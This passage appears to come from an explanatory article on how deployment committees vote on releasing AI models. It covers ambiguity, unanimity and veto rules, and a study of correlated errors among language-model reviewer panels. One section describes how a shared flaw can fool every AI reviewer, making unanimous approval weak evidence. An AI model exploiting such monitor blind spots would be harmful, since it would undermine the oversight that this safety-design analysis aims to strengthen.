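| 80% | 24.4% | 68.5% | 30.4% | 75.4% |
| 60–80% | 17.9% | 57.7% | 13.0% | 45.8% |
| 70–90% | 21.2% | 46.4% | 12.6% | 38.1% |

Averse students voted red after seeing blue less than half as often under uncertainty, as the theory suggests. Among all students, the rate barely changed if each range is compared with its midpoint. In statistical tests comparing 60–80% with a known 80%, uncertainty made averse students 16 to 20 percentage points less likely to vote red, but students as a whole only about 2 points less likely, and that smaller drop could be chance. After seeing red, averse students also voted red less often than at a known 80%, so some of their apparent honesty is a general reluctance to vote for the riskier option.

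Uncertainty about the starting probability is more harmful. The economist Andrew Ellis studied majority voting by members who share a set of starting probabilities, judge by the worst case and consider both mistakes equally bad. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* (Ryan, 2019) summarises his results. Suppose members put the initial chance of danger between 30% and 70%, and their tests are 60% accurate. After a warning the chance is between 39% and 78%, and after a reassuring result it is between 22% and 61%. Both ranges include 50%, so a member cannot determine from either result which way to vote. A member who tosses a coin has a 50% chance of voting correctly whether or not the danger is real. Ellis proves that there is then an equilibrium in which every member votes by coin toss, however large the committee.

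More accurate tests remove the problem. At 80% accuracy, the two ranges (63% to 90% and 10% to 37%) no longer overlap, and Ellis shows that a large committee can then reach the right decision almost every time.

Ryan applies the same assumptions to unanimity, but treats one of the two mistakes as worse than the other. A member who judges by the worst case must consider everything that might happen, not only the situation in which her vote is pivotal, because all of it affects which probability is worst for her. In the six-member example, the committee usually withholds the model whatever she does, which is a mistake only if the model is safe. Her worst case is therefore the lowest chance of danger, and if the initial chance is between 30% and 70%, she acts as though it were 30%. This makes members less careful about release. In one equilibrium, those with warnings vote for release 38% of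 the time instead of 27%, and the chance of releasing a dangerous model rises from 0.53% to 1.7%. Ryan proves that adding members never brings this risk down to zero, unless everyone always votes to withhold.

Fabrizi, Lippert and colleagues (2024), in *Unanimity under Ambiguity*, find all the equilibria of this model in which members follow the same strategy, and some are very poor. Suppose the six members' tests are 60% accurate and the initial chance of danger is between 5% and 20%. In one equilibrium, each member votes for release 68% of the time whatever their test shows, so the committee releases 10% of models, safe or dangerous. If members with reassuring results always voted for release and the others did so 45% of the time, the committee would release 9% of dangerous models and 23% of safe ones. Both error rates would fall, but members whose tests gave warnings would not keep to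 that arrangement. This example also has a better equilibrium. Fabrizi and colleagues show that in other cases members could reduce both error rates from any equilibrium except the one where nobody ever votes for release.

### Withholding when everyone agrees

Members may share aims with each other but not with the public body that sets their voting rule. In *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, Kattwinkel and Winter (2026) conclude that if the members are too keen on one option, the body should choose a rule that approves it only when the number of votes for it is neither too low nor too high. They note that ancient Jewish law had a similar rule, under which a court acquitted a defendant whom every judge found guilty of a capital crime.

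In one example, nine members each have a test that is right two-thirds of the time. The members want to release a model if at least three tests are reassuring, but the body wants at least five. If release requires five votes, a member whose test gave a warning changes the outcome only when exactly four others vote for release. If those four voted according to their tests, there are four reassuring results, which is enough for her. She therefore votes for release too, and the body can't rely on the vote count to show how many tests were reassuring.

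Suppose the model is initially 8/9 likely to be safe, the members would release it if it were more than 1/3 likely to be safe, and the body wants more than 8/9. The rule is to release the model if four to eight of the nine members vote for release. If a member with a warning votes for release, her vote secures the release she wants when exactly three others also vote for it. But if all eight others vote for release, her vote makes nine and blocks it. The possible loss slightly outweighs the possible gain, so she votes honestly. The committee then releases 35% of dangerous models and withholds 7% of safe ones. Under the members' preferred rule of three or more votes, those figures would be 62% and 0.8%.

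The rule's obvious drawback is that it withholds a model just when the evidence for its safety is strongest. It is also easy to defeat, because if members talk beforehand and discover that all nine are in favour, one can vote against so that the model goes ahead. Kattwinkel and Winter cite Ali and Bohren's finding that banning discussion can help under rules of this kind. But a ban would also stop members from sharing evidence, so a public body would usually do better to appoint members as cautious as it is.

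Full agreement can also be a sign that someone has improperly influenced the members. *When Consensus Acquits* considers courts that someone may have bribed or pressured. A captured court and an honest one are hardest to tell apart when every judge agrees, so a verdict with slight dissent can be more trustworthy. When a deployment committee approves an option unanimously, it could have someone check whether the developer selected the members or supplied all their evidence, but it doesn't need to reject the option just because the vote was unanimous.

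### Committees of AI agents

Developers increasingly use panels of language models to check facts, review code and judge other models' answers. The members of these panels tend to make the same mistakes, a problem that the jury models leave out. If five reviewers each wrongly approve 20% of dangerous models, all five will approve the same dangerous model only 0.03% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they always make the same errors.

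Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models approved or rejected items in four sets with known answers: factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Repeated judgments by the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three barely reduced the errors. Open-weight models from different families still had average correlations of about 0.6.

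Correlation between models limits how accurate a majority vote can be, however many models vote. Under Li and Hai's formula, a very large committee of models that are each 80% accurate and have a correlation of 0.6 is still wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one model alone.

They then estimated each model's errors on half of the items and used the estimates to set the number of votes needed on the other half. Their measure of loss combines wrong rejections and wrong approvals, each weighted by how serious it is.

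| How the committee sets the number of votes | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Costs of the two errors, treating errors as independent | 52.50 |
| Costs of the two errors and measured correlations | 50.77 |

Most of the improvement came from taking into account how serious wrong approvals and wrong rejections were, which needs no information about correlations. Measuring the correlations added a smaller gain, although it changed the number of votes required in about 41% of cases. Wrong approvals were at most four times as serious as wrong rejections in these tests, and none of the tasks resembled a deployment decision, so the gains may be different in size for deployment decisions.

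Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a split vote if errors are more correlated on bad items than on good ones. Suppose each of five reviewers independently approves 80% of safe models. Of dangerous models, 15% have a flaw that fools all five reviewers, and each reviewer independently approves about 6% of the rest. Exactly four approvals are then about 8,500 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, but five approvals are only about twice as likely. A committee with this pattern of errors should find out what its reviewers have in common before it acts on a unanimous vote.

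Human members' errors can also be correlated, especially if they all rely on the developer's report, and this changes the pivotal reasoning. If the other five members in the first example had all read the same report instead of running five tests, their votes would amount to a single reassuring result. A member with a warning from her own separate test would then think the model 50% likely to be safe and should vote to withhold.

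### Majority, supermajority or veto

A board whose members come from rival parties faces a different problem. Suppose the six-member board has four neutral members with the same aims and tests as before, one member from the developer, who always votes for release, and one from a competitor, who always votes to withhold. The table compares this board with the original one. In each cell, the first figure is the chance of releasing a dangerous model and the second is the chance of withholding a safe one. All figures assume members vote without discussion.

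| Rule | Six members with shared aims | Four neutral members and two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Any member can block release | 0.5%, 61% | 0%, 100% |
| Five votes | 0.3%, 32% | 0.4%, 57% |
| Four votes | 1.7%, 10% | 2.7%, 18% |
| Four votes, including a neutral chair's | 1.2%, 25% | 2.1%, 28% |

If members share aims, a majority vote works well here, and discussion makes the choice of voting rule less important. A board more worried about dangerous releases can require five votes. Giving every member a veto is worse on both counts than requiring five votes, unless members can talk first or a blocked release leads to new tests.

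If every member of the board with rivals has a veto, the competitor decides. Under a majority or supermajority rule, the two rivals' votes cancel out, so the neutral members decide. Giving a neutral chair a veto somewhat reduces the risk of a dangerous release, but the board then withholds more models that are safe. Discussion is less useful on this board because the two rivals will say whatever suits their side.

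A veto can still be useful if the board separates it from an ordinary no vote. Kattwinkel and Winter cite work by Bouton and co-authors, who argue that majority rule with a right of veto is better than unanimity when members sometimes have private reasons to oppose an option. Under unanimity, a member with a mild warning must either ignore it or block the release. With a separate veto, she can vote against release and let the majority decide. On the board with shared aims, nobody would need the veto, so the error rates would match those of the four-vote rule.

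The competitor would veto every release under that system too, so a mixed board should limit the veto's effect. The board could require the member to name a test that would settle the objection, and suspend the release until an outside evaluator has run the test. The board would then vote again, and the same member could not block the release a second time for the same reason. This rule would limit a competitor to delaying the release, at little loss to a member who has found a real danger.
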